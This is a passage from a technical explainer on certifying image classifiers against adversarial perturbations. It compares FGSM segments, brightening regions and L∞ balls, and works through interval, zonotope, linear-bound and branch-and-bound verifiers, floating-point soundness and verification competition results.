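Up to ε = 0.05, the margin is 0.09 − 0.1·ε, which falls slowly to 0.085. At that point the third pixel becomes darker than the second and h3 turns on. The margin is then 0.115 − 0.6·ε, which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.192. Extending the original slope would have wrongly predicted that the margin stays positive until ε = 0.9, when the third pixel is completely black.

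The gradient at the clean picture also does not show that the second pixel matters. Brightening that pixel never raises the margin, and darkening the third pixel always lowers it, so the worst image in the ball of radius ε has the second pixel brightened by ε and the third darkened by ε. Once ε reaches 0.025, h3 turns on and the margin of that image is 0.115 − 1.1·ε. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.115/1.1 ≈ 0.105, which is the exact distance to the nearest image of class B.

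FGSM finds no error at any budget between 0.105 and 0.192, although the ball contains one. The case ε = 0.12 is easy to check by hand.

| Image | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score A | Score B | Margin for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: (0.6, 0.85, 0.78) | 1.63 | 1.552 | 0.07 | 1.63 | 1.587 | 0.043 |
| Worst in the ball: (0.6, 0.97, 0.78) | 1.75 | 1.672 | 0.19 | 1.75 | 1.767 | −0.017 |

The crude search described earlier, which darkened the third pixel by 0.15 and stopped, was FGSM with ε = 0.15.

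Measurements on large networks also suggest that one long step uses the budget inefficiently. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for ε from 2 to 32, evidently in grey levels. Increasing ε sixteenfold changed the error rate by no more than about six percentage points. Iterated attacks avoid part of the problem by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each one.

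### Point, segment and ball

A claim that a classifier is "certified against FGSM at ε = 0.12" could refer to three different sets of images. The smallest set contains only the image that FGSM produces with a step of exactly 0.12. Checking this image doesn't require a verifier, because we can compute the gradient, construct the image and run the network on it once. The error rates in the 2014 paper come from this kind of check. Each is the share of test images for which the network misclassified the single attacked version.

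The FGSM segment contains the attacked images for every step up to a limit δ. Gehr and colleagues write it as

L(N, x, δ) = {x + ε·ρ : 0 ≤ ε ≤ δ}

Here ρ is the attack direction for network N at picture x. A proof for the segment also rules out attacks that work better with a smaller step. For a network trained against an iterated version of FGSM, AI2 proved that no step from 0 to 0.3 changes the class of a picture of a 0. An undefended network classified the same picture as a 9 when attacked with ε = 0.3.

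The largest of the three sets is the whole L∞ ball, which also includes the images off the line.

| Set of images | What settles it | Safe in the example up to |
|---|---|---|
| One FGSM image | one run of the network | ε ≈ 0.192 |
| FGSM segment | a proof for a straight line | ε ≈ 0.192 |
| L∞ ball | a proof for all n pixels at once | ε ≈ 0.105 |

At the same budget, a proof that the ball is safe also proves that the segment is safe, and a proof for the segment covers the attacked image at every step size up to the limit. A misclassified FGSM image shows that both the segment and the ball are unsafe. The reverse inferences do not hold. For instance, at ε = 0.12, the segment in the example is safe but the ball containing it is not.

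The attacked image and the segment have the same limit in the example because the margin only falls as the third pixel darkens. They can differ if a fourth unit, ReLU(0.65 − x3), adds twice its value to the score of A. This unit is off at the clean image, so the FGSM direction doesn't change. The network now misclassifies the images with steps between about 0.192 and 0.275 but correctly classifies the image at ε = 0.3, with a margin of 0.035. A tester who tried only ε = 0.3 would call the network robust, but no sound verifier could certify the segment.

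For a two-class linear model, the limits for all three sets coincide because the FGSM image is the worst case in the ball. In a deep network, the limits differ because units switch on and off. Even a proof for the segment doesn't cover images a short distance to the side of it, and an attacker who knows the network has no reason to stay on the segment. A certificate for the segment therefore shows only that this one-step attack fails from this image, and it should be reported that way.

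Neither the brightening region nor the FGSM segment contains the other. In the example, FGSM darkens the third pixel and brightening can only brighten it, so the two regions share only the original picture. Proofs for both regions would still not cover the error at (0.6, 0.97, 0.78).

### What the direction depends on

The direction ρ depends on the network, so two networks usually have different FGSM segments for the same image. If one is certified up to 0.1 and the other up to 0.2, the two proofs cover different images. An attacker can also use a direction computed from another network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, which reduced its error rate on examples made from its own gradient from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate was slightly higher, 19.6%, on examples made from the original network's gradient. A proof along the trained network's own segment would not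 have covered the examples made from the original network's gradient. A proof for the ball covers both kinds of example, because the ball is the same set for every network.

The attack direction also depends on the label used in the loss. In the example, computing the loss for class B instead of A reverses the direction to (0, 0, 1), so the attack brightens the third pixel and raises A's margin. If the picture really belongs to B but the network misclassifies it as A, FGSM with the true label therefore moves it further into the wrong class, and a check that only tests whether the prediction stays constant passes easily.

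A targeted version of FGSM lowers the loss for a class the attacker chooses instead of raising the loss for the correct class. With ten classes, an image has nine targeted directions besides the untargeted one, each with its own segment. A paper that reports results along a segment needs to state which direction it used.

Finally, the FGSM direction can change from one image to the next along the same segment. Once h3 is on, the margin in the example is 0.6·x3 − 0.5·x2, and the direction becomes (0, 1, −1). A step of 0.05 from the slightly altered picture (0.6, 0.85, 0.84) therefore brightens the second pixel and darkens the third, giving (0.6, 0.9, 0.79). This picture has a margin of 0.024 and lies 0.11 from the clean picture in the L∞ norm. A step of 0.11 from the clean picture leaves a larger margin of 0.049.

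### Clipping

Adding ε·ρ to an image can push pixel values below 0 or above 1. Attack software often clips these values, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes clipping as an option that users can configure in CleverHans, a software library of attacks. The definition of AI2's segment does not include clipping, so the segment may contain invalid images, with pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1.

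With clipping, each pixel moves at a constant rate until it reaches black or white and then stays there. The path of attacked images bends whenever a pixel reaches its limit, so it consists of straight segments. In an almost purely black and white image, such as an MNIST digit, most pixels either cannot move or can move across the full range. The path is then nearly straight, but its direction differs from ρ. For example, when ε = 0.3, a black pixel that FGSM would darken stays black on the clipped path but goes to −0.3 on AI2's line.

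A proof for the unclipped line doesn't cover the clipped path. Take the picture (0.6, 0.95, 0.9), for which h3 is on, the margin for A is 0.065 and the FGSM direction is (0, 1, −1). Suppose the network also has a unit ReLU(x2 − 1) that adds twice its value to the score of A. This unit is off for every valid picture, because no valid pixel exceeds 1. At ε = 0.1, the two versions of the attack give

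- unclipped: (0.6, 1.05, 0.8), with a margin of 0.055
- clipped: (0.6, 1, 0.8), with a margin of −0.02

Along the unclipped line, the margin falls to 0.01 at ε = 0.05 and then rises again, so a verifier could certify the line at any step up to 0.1 and beyond. That proof would be valid, but it relies on images with pixel values outside the valid range. Along the clipped path, the network makes an error from ε ≈ 0.067. Without the extra unit, the opposite happens, and the unclipped line fails at ε ≈ 0.059, before the clipped path does.

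One remedy is to certify each straight piece of the clipped path separately. There are at most n + 1 pieces, because each pixel can reach its limit only once. Another is to add a layer at the front of the network, like the one suggested for camera saturation, that clips the input using the identity clip(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)). This layer maps the unclipped straight line exactly onto the clipped path.

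Clipping is less of a problem for the ball. Clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value, so a proof for the full ball also covers the clipped attack. Restricting the ball to valid pixel values makes verification easier, and on a mostly black digit it halves the range of most pixels.

### Exact analysis along a line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that can check the FGSM segment exactly for a ReLU network. It divides a line of inputs into pieces on which the network is linear. A layer that only takes weighted sums keeps a straight line straight, so it adds no breaks. At a ReLU layer, the algorithm cuts the line wherever the input to a unit crosses zero, then passes each piece on to the next layer. If a unit's input is Q at one end of a piece and R at the other, it crosses zero at the fraction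 −Q/(R − Q) of the way along, provided that this fraction lies between 0 and 1.

For the example picture and a limit of 0.3, the input to h3 rises from −0.05 to 0.25 along the segment, crossing zero one sixth of the way, at ε = 0.05. The inputs to h1 and h2 stay positive, so there are no other breaks. The margin is 0.09 at the start, 0.085 at the break and −0.065 at the end. Since the margin changes linearly within each piece, it reaches zero at 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.085/0.15 ≈ 0.192, which matches the earlier result.

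On each piece, the difference between any two class scores is linear in ε, so it is lowest at an endpoint. A classifier that is correct at both endpoints of every piece is therefore correct on the whole segment. Once the endpoints are known, running the network on each of them is a sound and complete check, ignoring ties and rounding errors.

For a network with l ReLU layers of d units each, Sotoudeh and Thakur give an upper limit on the number of pieces. It grows like d^l, which is polynomial in the network's width but exponential in its depth. In practice, they found that most units don't switch along a line, and the algorithm often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. For three CIFAR-10 networks, they also divided lines that run from a black image to a test picture. These lines had about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average, few enough to check every break.

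Testing a finite number of steps is less reliable. Along one line of inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network, ExactLine found a stretch where the network advised a strong left turn, although it advised a weak left on both sides. Sampling points along the same line missed it. An FGSM segment may contain a similar stretch, although Goodfellow and colleagues offer some evidence that errors tend to be broad. When they varied ε for one MNIST image of a 4, the class scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong predictions persisted over wide ranges of ε.

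Sotoudeh and Thakur also used ExactLine to test the explanation behind FGSM, which they read as assuming that a picture and its attacked version lie on the same linear piece. They found that the line between the two crosses many pieces. On one of their two datasets, the FGSM line of a normally trained network had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random line, though the ratio was 0.99 or lower for a quarter of the lines. In an example on their poster, a picture of a bird has a density of 212.60 along the FGSM direction, where the network changes its answer to "cat", and 129.46 along a random direction, where it still answers "bird".

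A line can have many breaks and still be almost straight if the slopes hardly change. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients further along the line. The average error was over 250%, and they concluded that their results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

The result is convincing evidence that the linear approximation is inaccurate over a whole FGSM step, but it doesn't show that the direction is a poor one. In the three-pixel network, the gradient of the margin changes from (0, 0, 0.1) to (0, −0.5, 0.6) when h3 turns on, a difference about seven times the length of the original gradient. Yet darkening the third pixel still lowers the margin, six times as fast as before. Goodfellow and colleagues require only that the direction has a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss, which is a much weaker condition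 than a constant gradient. The finding does mean that certification can't use the slope at the original picture to bound what happens further along the step.

In the same experiments, networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the input. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network more robust or whether robust training produces fewer pieces as a side effect.

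Even ExactLine may be unnecessary for 8-bit image files, as with a brightness shift shared by all pixels. Once the direction is fixed, steps of up to 0.3 can produce only 76 altered files, so a tester can clip each one and run the network on it.

### Short segments on large networks

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* applies a similar idea to VGG16 and VGG19, two large networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Its segments run along a different attack, DeepFool, which looks for a small change that just crosses a class boundary. If v is the difference between the attacked image and the original, the region is

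{x + (l + δ)·v : 0 ≤ δ ≤ δmax}

Here l is how far along the attack the segment starts, and δmax is its length as a fraction of v. The paper uses lengths of 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. A segment "at 98% of the attack" therefore begins at 0.98·v and ends at 0.9800001·v or 0.9800002·v. It does not include the path from the original picture to 0.98·v.

With 20 pictures of bell peppers, the method proved 17 segments safe on VGG16 at 96%, 97% and 98%. On VGG19, it proved all 20 safe at 96% and 97%, and 19 at 98%. These percentages do not measure a perturbation budget. Every DeepFool vector ends at a misclassified image, so a network that fails only after a very large change and one that fails after a tiny change could both pass at 97%. Comparing them also requires the size of v.

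For one of the pictures, the paper compares an exact version of its method with a faster approximate one. Both versions proved VGG16 safe at all six levels tested, from 50% to about 99% of the way to the attacked image, in roughly a minute per segment. They proved VGG19 safe up to 97%. At 98%, the exact version found an image that the network classifies as a strawberry, while the approximate version returned "unknown". VGG19's answer therefore changes between 97% and 98%. A change this close to the attacked image is expected, because DeepFool aims to end just past a boundary.

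The segments are so short that these proofs add very little to a test of a single image. Covering the whole path from the original image to the attacked one would take five million segments of the longer kind. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel near 200 would have to change by dozens of grey levels in the full attack before its movement along one of these segments changed its single-precision value. Just running VGG19 on the image at 98% would probably have revealed the strawberry error.

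The experiment does show that set-based verification can run on networks of this size, which is how the paper presents it. For VGG19 at 50% of the attack, doubling the segment's length from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the exact version's running time from 234 to 1,770 seconds and the approximate version's from 72 to 197 seconds.

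## Proving that no image in the region is misclassified

ExactLine can check an FGSM segment exactly because it only has to find the points on a line where units switch on or off. A brightening region with 84 free pixels has 84 dimensions, and the units can cut it into too many pieces to list. AI2 therefore computes a simpler set that is certain to contain all the scores the region produces, and checks the margin on that set. Gehr and colleagues took this method, called abstract interpretation, from the analysis of ordinary computer programs.

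Both regions suit a first test of such a verifier, because AI2 can describe them without error. Its main tool is the zonotope, a set of points written as a centre plus bounded multiples of fixed directions. For the example picture (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the brightening region is

x1 = 0.6

x2 = 0.925 + 0.075·e1

x3 = 0.95 + 0.05·e2

where e1 and e2, known as noise symbols, can each take any value from −1 to 1. The FGSM segment up to a step of 0.3 needs only one symbol, since x3 = 0.75 + 0.15·e1 and the other pixels stay fixed. Neither description adds or omits an image. If the proof then fails, either the region contains a real error or the verifier lost precision inside the network. A rotated picture has no such exact description, so a failed proof there could also come from images that the verifier added at the start.

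The L∞ ball is also a zonotope, but a larger one. For an MNIST image it needs 784 noise symbols, compared with 84 for the brightened 8 and one for an FGSM segment. Fewer noise symbols usually mean narrower ranges inside the network and fewer units that could be on or off. A single number, the budget, also sets the difficulty of each test, so a tester can raise it until the verifier fails.

### Following the region through the layers

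Each layer of a ReLU network starts with an affine step, which takes weighted sums and adds constants. A convolutional layer does the same with a small set of weights that it slides across the picture. Affine steps turn a zonotope into another zonotope with no loss. In the example, substituting the pixels into the inputs of the three units gives

x2 + x3 = 1.875 + 0.075·e1 + 0.05·e2

x2 + 0.9·x3 = 1.78 + 0.075·e1 + 0.045·e2

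x2 − x3 = −0.025 + 0.075·e1 − 0.05·e2

The range of each expression is its centre plus or minus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The first two inputs are always positive, so h1 and h2 equal their inputs throughout the region. The third ranges from −0.15 to 0.1, so h3 is off for some images and on for others. No zonotope can represent the bend in this unit's output exactly, so the verifier has to enclose the output in a larger set.

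AI2 splits the zonotope into two cases. It keeps the unit's value when x2 − x3 ≥ 0 and sets the value to 0 when x2 − x3 < 0. It then encloses both results in one new zonotope, an operation called a join. AI2 handles max pooling layers the same way. These layers keep only the largest value in each small patch, so AI2 uses one case for each value that could be the largest.

This treatment can lose precision twice. The images with x2 ≥ x3 form a triangle, which is not a zonotope. One way to apply the condition is to narrow the ranges of the noise symbols, but here that produces the square in which both pixels lie between 0.9 and 1, and half of that square violates the condition. Joining the two copies then adds the space between them. AI2 can postpone this second loss by merging zonotopes only when there are more than N, but this takes more time.

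DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), replaces the split and the join with a single formula. If the input z of a unit ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above, DeepZ writes the output as

λ·z + μ + μ·e, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2·(u − l))

and e is a new noise symbol. The formula describes a strip between two parallel lines of slope λ. The upper line meets the graph of the ReLU at both ends of the range, and the lower line touches it at zero. Singh and colleagues prove that no other strip of this kind encloses the graph in a smaller area.

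For h3, l = −0.15 and u = 0.1, so λ = 0.4 and μ = 0.03. DeepZ replaces the unit by 0.4·(x2 − x3) + t, where t can be anything from 0 to 0.06. This allows outputs from −0.06 to 0 at the lowest input, −0.15, and from 0.04 to 0.1 at the highest, 0.1. Both ranges include the true output. The formula changes only the expression for this unit, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols. Singh and colleagues describe AI2's general-purpose join as slower and less precise.

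In the last step, AI2 checks whether any point in the final output set gives another class a score at least as high as the original class's score. If no point does, the prediction is the same throughout the region.

The first enclosing set is the region itself. At each layer, the analysis produces a new set that contains the correct result for every point in the previous one, so the final set contains the network's true scores for every image in the region. Gehr and colleagues prove this for boxes, zonotopes and any other shape whose basic operations are sound. But a point with a negative margin in the final set does not show that the region is unsafe, because it may be a point that no image produces.

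### Two attempts at the same proof

The enclosing shape that takes the least computation is a box, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. The table tracks the region for δ = 0.2 through the three-pixel network, first with these intervals and then with a DeepZ-style zonotope. The new symbol e3 comes from h3.

| Quantity | Intervals | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.75 to 2 | 1.875 + 0.075·e1 + 0.05·e2 |
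| h2 | 1.66 to 1.9 | 1.78 + 0.075·e1 + 0.045·e2 |
| h3 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.02 + 0.03·e1 − 0.02·e2 + 0.03·e3 |
| Score A | 1.75 to 2 | 1.875 + 0.075·e1 + 0.05·e2 |
| Score B | 1.66 to 1.95 | 1.79 + 0.09·e1 + 0.035·e2 + 0.015·e3 |
| Margin | −0.20 to 0.34 | 0.085 − 0.015·e1 + 0.015·e2 − 0.015·e3 |
| Lowest margin | −0.20 | 0.04 |

Intervals give a lowest margin of −0.20, so the answer is "unknown". This margin is the lowest score for A, 1.75, minus the highest score for B, 1.95. No image produces both scores, because A scores 1.75 only when both pixels are at their darkest, and B gets near 1.95 only when they are brighter.

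The affine steps cause all of the lost precision. The exact difference between h1 and h2 is 0.1·x3, which is at least 0.09, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only −0.15. These two bounds differ by 0.24, which is the full gap between −0.20 and 0.04. The ReLU loses no precision here, because 0 to 0.1 is the exact range of h3.

The zonotope keeps track of the pixels that h1 and h2 share. Its lowest margin is 0.085 − 3 × 0.015 = 0.04, which is positive, so the region is safe. The same proof in terms of pixels fits on one line:

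margin ≥ 0.1·x3 − 0.5·(0.4·(x2 − x3) + 0.06) = 0.3·x3 − 0.2·x2 − 0.03 ≥ 0.27 − 0.2 − 0.03 = 0.04

This bound is exact because the partly brightened image (0.6, 1, 0.9) has a margin of 0.04, the lowest in the region.

The proof depends on the verifier subtracting the scores before it computes a range. In the zonotope, A ranges from 1.75 to 2 and B from 1.65 to 1.93. These ranges overlap, so a program that compared only the ranges could not have completed the proof.

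Raising δ above 0.2 can free only one more pixel, the first, at δ = 0.4, and that pixel has no influence on any unit. The proof therefore holds for every δ up to 1, so the certified bound for brightening is 1, the largest possible. The L∞ ball, by contrast, contains a misclassified image once the budget reaches about 0.105. An image with valid pixel values can be assigned to B only if its third pixel is below about 0.833, and brightening never takes that pixel below 0.9.

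Repeating both calculations for the other two regions gives the following limits.

| Region | Intervals prove it safe up to | The zonotope proves it safe up to | Actually safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening region | just under 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM segment | about 0.077 | about 0.192 | about 0.192 |
| L∞ ball | about 0.023 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |

Just under 0.1, the brightening region contains only the original picture, so intervals prove nothing useful about brightening here. Both columns use the same network, so a low certified bound can result from the verifier as much as from the classifier.

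### A safe region that gets "unknown"

This example unusually favors the zonotope, which reaches the exact limit in all three rows because only one unit is undecided and the lowest margin occurs where the upper line of the strip meets the ReLU. A small change to the network removes this advantage. In the changed network, h3 adds half its value to the score of A instead of B, and the score of B gains a constant 0.08. The margin is then 0.1·x3 + 0.5·h3 − 0.08, which is never below 0.01 in the region for δ = 0.2.

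The region is still safe, but the DeepZ-style zonotope now gives a lowest margin of −0.01. This is because the lower line of the strip allows h3 to be −0.06 when the second pixel is darkest and the third is brightest, although a real ReLU never outputs a negative number. A flat strip that keeps h3 between 0 and 0.1 would have given a lowest margin of 0.01, which proves the region safe, even though its area is 0.025 instead of 0.015. The strip with the smallest area is a sensible default, but it does not always give the best margin.

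*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which allows the two lines to have different slopes. For each unit, DeepPoly stores a range and one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound, both written in terms of earlier units. An undecided ReLU gets the same upper line as in DeepZ. Its lower line is either 0 or the input z, whichever encloses the smaller area. Here u is smaller than −l, so DeepPoly uses 0. Substituting the bounds backwards through the layers to the pixels gives a lowest margin of 0.01, which is positive and therefore proves that no image in the region is misclassified. Keeping both lower bounds would be more precise, but the number of constraints could grow very quickly from layer to layer.

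CROWN also works with linear bounds, and a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts them to the property to be proved. For an undecided ReLU, the line a·z is a valid lower bound for any slope a from 0 to 1. α-CROWN searches for good values of a by gradient ascent instead of fixing them in advance. If the search stops early, the bound may be weak, but it is still valid.

When no single set of bounds is good enough, branch and bound divides the problem into cases. In the modified network, the verifier can treat h3 being off and h3 being on as separate cases. If h3 is off, the margin is 0.1·x3 − 0.08, which is at least 0.01. If h3 is on, the margin is 0.1·x3 + 0.5·(x2 − x3) − 0.08, which is also at least 0.01, provided the verifier uses the fact that x2 ≥ x3 in this case. If it uses only the fact that both pixels lie between 0.9 and 1, as with AI2's narrowed noise symbols, the bound drops to −0.03 and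 the split does not help. The β-CROWN method includes conditions such as x2 ≥ x3 when it calculates the bounds.

A verifier can also split the region itself. For the original three-pixel network, plain intervals can prove every piece safe once the rectangle is divided into a 7 by 5 grid. This works well with few free pixels, but with 84, halving each range just once would produce 2^84 boxes, or about 2 × 10^25. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore tend to split undecided units instead. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with every unit, but good bounds let the verifier settle many cases early.

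### Choosing a verifier

These methods differ in what they remember about each unit, and so in cost.

| Method | What it keeps for each unit | Cost | If it cannot prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | lowest and highest value | about twice an ordinary run | unknown |
| Zonotopes | a centre and a coefficient for each noise symbol | grows with the number of undecided units | unknown |
| Linear bounds | one lower and one upper linear bound, and a range | repeated substitution through earlier layers | unknown |
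| Branch and bound | bounds for every open case | exponential in the worst case | counterexample or timeout |

The figure for intervals comes from the tutorial notebook *Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, which also warns that zonotopes can grow hundreds of times larger, particularly in memory. More precise shapes quickly become impractical. For example, general polyhedra took several days on the smallest networks that Gehr and colleagues tested.

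Current tools combine several of these methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN came first. It runs linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors, and uses an exact optimisation program for some smaller networks. Vibecheck, which came second, combines zonotopes, linear bounds and its own branch and bound. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third and is based on zonotopes, so they are still competitive eight years after AI2. NeuralSAT came fourth with a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of unit states leads to a contradiction, it uses that contradiction to rule out similar combinations later.

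The ranking combines results on 30 sets of problems, from image classifiers to aircraft collision avoidance, so the top-ranked tool may not be the best on brightening regions. For someone with a single network to check, a reasonable start is the procedure used by SuperSimple, which finished ninth. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three are inconclusive, so only the regions marked "unknown" need a complete search.

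Neither an "unknown" nor a timeout settles whether the region contains a misclassified image. Rerunning the same interval or zonotope analysis will give the same "unknown", so the user needs a more precise method, a smaller perturbation budget or a stronger attack. If branch and bound times out, a longer run may give an answer, though nobody can predict how much longer it will need.

Timeouts become common as networks get deeper and perturbation budgets get larger. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on L∞ balls around MNIST pictures. On a two-layer network with ε = 0.03, it timed out on 4 of 993 pictures. On a six-layer network with ε = 0.05, it proved 102 of 840 pictures safe, found counterexamples for 507 and timed out on 231. The six-layer network is therefore robust on between 12% and 40% of these pictures.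 Reporting only the 12% would count every timeout as a failure of the classifier.

Timeouts can leave it unclear which of two classifiers is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to certify, with ε = 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The verifier proved 66.0% of the test pictures safe for the narrower network and 60.3% for the wider one, and it timed out on 6.6% and 14.3%, respectively. The true share of safe pictures is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust. Across all six networks in that experiment, α,β-CROWN ran for a total of about 35 days on the 2,994 tasks it did not finish.

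A "falsified" verdict should also be checked by looking at the counterexample image. For the two-layer network at ε = 0.03, Afzal and colleagues checked the counterexamples against the predictions of nine other classifiers. In 48 of 695 cases, the other classifiers' predictions supported the new label, which suggests that the altered digit may actually look like a different digit.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

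Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation. These rounding errors could lead a verifier to produce a false proof. DeepZ guards against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. By contrast, the DeepPoly paper notes that Reluplex, the complete verifier in AI2's comparison, is unsound for floating-point arithmetic.

Careful rounding in the verifier does not account for rounding in the deployed classifier. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program.

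Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the precision and on the order of operations. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is exactly 1, and 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 when working from left to right. In the same order, 32-bit arithmetic gives 0 because it rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24. If the program subtracts 2^24 from 2^24 before adding 1, it gets 1 at either precision.

Suppose that a fourth unit in the three-pixel network computes this sum and adds it to the score of A, and that a constant 1 is added to the score of B. In exact arithmetic the two additions cancel, so the margin is still at least 0.04 throughout the brightening region. In a 32-bit program that adds from left to right, the sum is 0 instead of 1, so the margin drops by 1. The program then assigns every image in the region to B, including the original picture, even though the proof is correct for the exact function.

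Szász and colleagues did the same to a real MNIST classifier. They added units that detect how the computer carries out a sum and change the predictions if it does so in a particular way. One of the altered networks classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

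They then ran ten verifier configurations on the altered networks, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN. All ten missed the network that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to the order of operations, although no deployment environment in the study triggered the hardest one. All ten caught the easiest of the three, because bounds calculated in the usual left-to-right order already cover the altered result. Only DeepZ, DeepPoly and the two verifiers built on them caught the medium one. Szász and colleagues attribute that success to luck, since they prove that the underlying methods offer no general guarantee.

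The demonstration matters most to anyone who verifies a network from a source they do not trust, because someone had to plant these units deliberately. Rounding errors in an ordinary small network are tiny by comparison. In the unmodified three-pixel network, 32-bit rounding changes the scores by less than a millionth, too little to overturn a margin of 0.04. Rounding is a greater risk when the margin is close to zero, and the errors can accumulate in a deep network.

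One precaution is to require a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error. When n numbers are added in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, a standard bound on the error is (n − 1) × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For the planted sum, the bound is about 4, far more than the margin, so the altered network would not be certified. In deep networks, however, these bounds add up from layer to layer and may exceed the margins of harmless networks too.

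Another approach is to make the program always carry out its operations in the same order. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network, provided the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check computations carried out on different machines, lists several reasons why the order can vary, such as the scheduling of parallel work. It also notes that software designed to give identical results every time is slower and costly to build.

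Verifying the program code directly would avoid the gap, but this does not yet work well. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC answered 371 correctly but 121 incorrectly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses the problem, using limits on how fast a network's scores can change.

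The verification competition changed its rules in 2026 for related reasons. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small tolerance, so a proof of safety and a counterexample for the same region could both count as correct. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of the software. If the counterexample succeeds only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the scores, the tool still earns its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on these borderline images still depends on the software that runs the network.

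## Comparing verifiers and defences on these regions

Whether a proof succeeds depends on both the verifier and the network. Researchers can therefore use the same regions to compare verifiers on one network, to see which proves the most, or to compare defences, which are training methods meant to resist attacks, to see which makes a network easiest to certify with a given verifier. Gehr and colleagues made both comparisons with AI2, using brightening regions for the verifiers and FGSM segments for the defences.

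### AI2, intervals and Reluplex

The brightening test used ten pictures from each dataset and six budgets from 0.001 to 0.085, giving 60 regions per dataset. On a convolutional network for MNIST, intervals proved none of the regions safe at δ = 0.025 or above, while zonotopes proved eight of the ten (80%) safe at both 0.025 and 0.045. Both methods were tested on the same pictures, so a lucky choice of pictures cannot explain such a gap. The 80% is much less certain, since eight successes out of ten would fit a true share anywhere between about 45% and 97% if the pictures were a random sample.

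The choice of shape mattered less on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, where intervals and zonotopes proved the same regions at 0.065 and 0.085. AI2 finished within an hour on that network and within a minute and a half on the MNIST network.

Gehr and colleagues also tested fully connected networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The largest have nine layers of 200 units. For MNIST, the table includes the version of AI2 that keeps up to 64 zonotopes separate. The last column leaves out δ = 0.001, where the region contains only the original picture, so both intervals and zonotopes trivially get ten successes.

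| Nine-layer network | Method | Proved, all six budgets | Proved, without δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Intervals | 11 of 60 | 1 of 50 |
| MNIST | Zonotopes | 43 of 60 | 33 of 50 |
| MNIST | Up to 64 zonotopes | 45 of 60 | 35 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Intervals | 25 of 60 | 15 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Zonotopes | 35 of 60 | 25 of 50 |

The correction lowers the success rate of intervals most. On MNIST, their rate falls from 18% to 2%, whereas the rate for zonotopes falls from 72% to 66%. Zonotopes proved all ten MNIST regions at δ = 0.005, which is barely a harder test, and 23 of 40 at the four larger budgets.

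The published figures conflict, so the benefit of keeping 64 zonotopes is hard to determine. Gehr and colleagues write that the 64-zonotope version proved more regions than a single zonotope at each of the four larger budgets. That would bring its total to at least 47, but they give the total as 45.

Reluplex, the complete verifier, had an hour for each region and proved none of the 60 on the nine-layer MNIST network. On a network with six layers of 200 units it proved 3, while AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57. The zero is odd because it includes the ten regions at δ = 0.001, each of which one run of the network would settle. Reluplex must have had trouble with the size of the network, or crashed, as it did on some of the other problems. On networks with up to 600 units it usually finished within minutes, and the two verifiers proved roughly the same regions. When Gehr and colleagues removed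 the time limit and gave Reluplex regions that AI2 had already proved safe on the large networks, it often ran for more than 24 hours.

Reluplex found counterexamples for some regions on the nine-layer network. No sound verifier can prove those regions safe, so AI2, which proved 45 of the 60 regions, proved a larger share of the safe ones.

### Charon and the unsafe regions

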